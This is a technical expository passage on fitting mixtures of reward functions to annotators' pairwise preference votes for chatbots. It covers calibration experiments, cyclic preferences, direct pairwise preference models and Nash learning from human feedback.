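The missing rankings can prevent a mixture of linear reward functions from matching annotators' votes, even when every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose that d is a compromise between three other responses, a, b and c, and that each of its features is the average of theirs. Every linear reward function then gives d the average of their scores, so d can't beat all three. In any mixture of these functions, the fractions p(d,a), p(d,b) and p(d,c) therefore sum to at most 2. If 80% of annotators rank d first, their votes give a sum of at least 2.4, which no such mixture can match.

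Shared features also connect different prompts. Suppose annotators compare two responses, A and B, on each of three prompts. On the first prompt, A has more detail and less warmth than B. On the second, A has more warmth and less humour, and on the third, A has more humour and less detail. If these differences are all the same size, they sum to zero, so no linear reward function can prefer A on all three prompts. In a mixture of such functions, the fractions of votes for A must therefore satisfy the triangle inequality, even though each prompt has only one pair.

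Dong and colleagues study how features affect a single reward function. They split its excess error into two parts. One arises when the features don't distinguish responses that people judge differently, and the other when no single list of scores fits the preferences that the features do distinguish. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second by revealing cycles. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total was often smallest with a moderate number of features.

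However, an unrestricted scoring function can ignore extra detail, so more detailed features can't make its best possible fit worse. The increases in total error must therefore come from limits on the scoring function, the data or the training. The second part of the error is also specific to using a single reward function. Dong and colleagues assume that every annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model, so the pooled preferences are always realizable, and a large enough set of reward functions could remove this part of the error.

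### Training a calibrated set

Halpern and colleagues tested pairwise calibration on real votes. Their method adds one reward function at a time:

1. Train a reward function to predict the fraction of annotators who prefer one response to another, instead of only the majority's choice.
2. For every pair, subtract the current set's prediction from the observed fraction.
3. Train a new reward function to predict what is left, starting from the same language model as before.
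4. Add it to the set, adjust all the weights to minimize the squared error, and return to the second step.

During training, a logistic curve replaces each reward function's yes-or-no vote, because small changes to a model's parameters usually don't change such a vote. Like RUMRUNNER, the method looks for a component that supplies what the current mixture lacks. It isn't guaranteed to find the best set.

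(For a single prompt with known fractions, we can instead search for the rankings directly. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, look for a limited number of weighted rankings whose total error is as small as possible. In their example with four options, the best single ranking has a total error of 1.0 over the six pairs. Adding the reverse ranking with a weight of 0.1 reduces the error to 0.4, and a mixture of three rankings is exact.)

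Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward functions on each of four datasets, using Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On prompts kept out of training, two to four reward functions had a smaller error than any single reward function could achieve. The gains levelled off at around six.

The comparison is with a reward function that always picks the majority's choice and never expresses doubt. If a share p of the annotators is in the majority, its squared error is (1 − p)². This is a weak standard when annotators disagree a lot. An equal mixture of any reward function and its exact opposite predicts ½ for every pair, with a squared error of (p − ½)². The difference between the two errors is

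(1 − p)² − (p − ½)² = ¾ − p,

so two opposite functions that have learned nothing beat the best single one whenever the average majority is below 75%. The last column applies this formula to the averages that Halpern and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Average votes per pair | Average majority | Advantage of always predicting ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
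| PersonalLLM | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

The results for Reddit TL;DR, in which people compare summaries of online posts, are therefore more impressive than those for MultiPref. A single Bradley–Terry model, which can assign probabilities between 0 and 1, would have been a harder baseline to beat on all four datasets.

A set of reward functions might match the votes on average but include some extreme ones. Halpern and colleagues measure how extreme a function is by the probability that it disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. Let D be the lowest such probability that any reward function can achieve. They prove that in a perfectly calibrated set, functions that disagree with annotators more than β × D of the time have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1), for any β of at least 2. This is because functions in such a set disagree with the best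 function, the one that achieves D, on an average share D of pairs. Those that disagree with it much more often can therefore have only a small total weight, and the rest are similar enough to it that they can't disagree with annotators much more often than it does.

The guarantee is useful only when annotators mostly agree. In Reddit TL;DR, D is at least 0.16. If it is exactly 0.16, functions that disagree with annotators more than 48% of the time (3D) can have at most half of the weight, and those that disagree more than 80% of the time (5D) at most a quarter. In MultiPref, D is at least 0.37, so 3D is more than 100% and the bound at β = 3 rules out no functions. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove extreme functions without looking at the votes again, but removing a quarter of the weight can shift a fraction by as much as 25 percentage points.

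They also prove that a set of reward functions with a small error on enough training comparisons has a similar error on new ones. For eight linear reward functions with 4,096 features each, the complexity term in their bound is about 7.3 million, and the bound is informative only with many more comparisons than that. Their largest dataset has 263,256, so the measured errors on new prompts are better evidence than the theorem.

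Calibrated reward functions don't guarantee calibrated chatbots. Developers usually tune a chatbot to score well on a reward function while staying close to its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues show that the tuned chatbot's probability of choosing one response over another depends on the rewards of the two responses and on how likely the original chatbot was to give each. This probability also follows a Bradley–Terry formula, so a set of such chatbots has the same limits as any other mixture.

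### Are annotators' votes realizable?

The experiments by Halpern and colleagues don't answer this question, because the votes in their datasets could rarely violate the conditions. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, so a mixture of rankings can reproduce any set of votes. PersonalLLM has eight responses per prompt and votes on all 28 pairs, but its voters are ten reward models that each score all eight responses, so a mixture of ten rankings reproduces the votes exactly. MultiPref has about two pairs per prompt on average, and a loop requires at least three.

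The remaining errors could arise because the training method missed a better set of reward functions, because the reward functions can't predict the votes from the text, or because the small number of votes per pair added noise. With four votes per pair, noise alone can add as much as 0.06 to the squared error of a perfectly calibrated set. Cyclic preferences could also contribute, but Halpern and colleagues don't separate these causes.

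A direct test would need several responses per prompt, with random annotators from the same population voting on every pair. Large violations would be easy to detect. Suppose nine out of ten independent votes agree with each step of a loop of three. If the true majorities were 2/3, the chance of at least 27 of the 30 votes agreeing would be about 0.3%. Smaller violations, such as a loop of 70% majorities, would take far more votes to detect.

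The computation would be manageable too. The corner-based test that *Do large language models rank moral values?* uses for seven moral principles involves only 5,040 rankings, and it would work just as well for seven responses to a prompt. With so few votes per pair, however, it would have to allow for sampling error.

### Predicting each pair directly

A model that directly predicts the result of each comparison doesn't need to score responses. One such model, PairRM, reads both responses together and estimates which one people would prefer. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes training it on each pair in both orders.

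Another type gives each response a position instead of a score. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the simplest version of the *general preference model*, in which every response is a point on a circle. If a fraction p of people prefer a to b, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) are proportional to the sine of the angle from b to a. A 90% majority has log-odds of about 2.20, so we can produce the loop of 90% majorities by placing the three responses 120 degrees apart, where the sine is 0.866, and multiplying the sine by 2.54. With more circles, the model can reproduce any pattern whose fractions are strictly between 0 and 1.

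*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that follows from scores and a cyclic part. With three responses, the cyclic part is the average of the log-odds around the loop. For the earlier pattern with majorities of 70%, 65% and 60%, the log-odds are 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41, so the cyclic part is 0.62. The remainders after subtracting it sum to zero, so a list of scores can produce them. A mixture of rankings can reproduce this pattern, so a large cyclic part doesn't mean that a set of reward functions would fail.

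*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proposes a model in which each response has three scores, and the response that is higher on at least two of them wins, after some random noise. Suppose the three scores follow Condorcet's three rankings, abc, bca and cab. A mixture picks one of these rankings at random for each comparison, so a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each 2/3 of the time. The proposed model instead takes the majority of all three rankings in every comparison, so without noise each of those preferences wins every time. Adding noise can reduce this to 90%.

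A person who weighs several criteria in this way would have truly cyclic preferences. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people whose priorities may conflict, such as saving the most lives and protecting family members. When a survey forces such a person to choose, the answer may be arbitrary. In the paper's simulations, letting people say they are undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The paper also shows that some priorities, such as not harming one group disproportionately, depend on many decisions taken together, so separate pairwise answers can miss them completely.

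The flexibility of direct models has several drawbacks. One is that a cycle leaves no clear best response. Nash learning from human feedback handles this by choosing responses at random, using the unbeaten probabilities described earlier. For the loop of 90% majorities, each response gets a probability of 1/3. For the loop with 70%, 65% and 60%, the probabilities of a, b and c are 33%, 22% and 44%.

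Randomizing doesn't always protect minorities, though. Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, Nash learning always chooses the same response exactly when that response beats every other by a majority. In one example, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51%. Nash learning then always chooses the fourth, although nearly half of the people prefer each alternative to it. This pattern is realizable, so a set of reward functions could represent both sides. They also show that when labelers have random rankings, such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labelers, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

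Pásztor and colleagues instead use two models. The first gives a response that is hard to beat, and the second sees that response and tries to improve on it. In the cycle with 70%, 65% and 60%, the first model picks a, which loses to c by only 60% to 40%, and the second then picks c. Running the second model again on each new response goes through the rest of the cycle, so a user can see every response in it and choose one.

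Direct models also lose the limits that one comparison places on another, such as the 80% minimum in the example of Bob's advisor. Makhijani and Ugander point out that a model with a separate number for each pair gives no information about a pair missing from the data. PairRM can predict the preference for such a pair from the text, but nothing keeps that prediction consistent with its others.

Models that allow cycles can also be harder to fit. Training a simple Bradley–Terry model is a *concave* problem, in which any local best fit is the best overall. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that describes each option by its own list of numbers can have this property and also allow cycles. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability above ½. The average of the winners' lists (a, b and c) is the same as the average of the losers' lists (b, c and a), so the model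 gives a probability of exactly ½ when it compares the two averages. If the logarithm of the probability were concave, its value there would be at least the average of the three original logarithms, which is more than the logarithm of ½, so it cannot be concave. This matters less for chatbots, because training a large neural network is not a concave problem even when the network produces a single score.

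Choosing among many responses can also take more computation. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 evaluations with one reward function and 800 with a set of eight. Comparing every pair with PairRM would take 4,950 evaluations, or twice as many if it checks both orders. The general preference model avoids most of this work because it computes each response's position only once.
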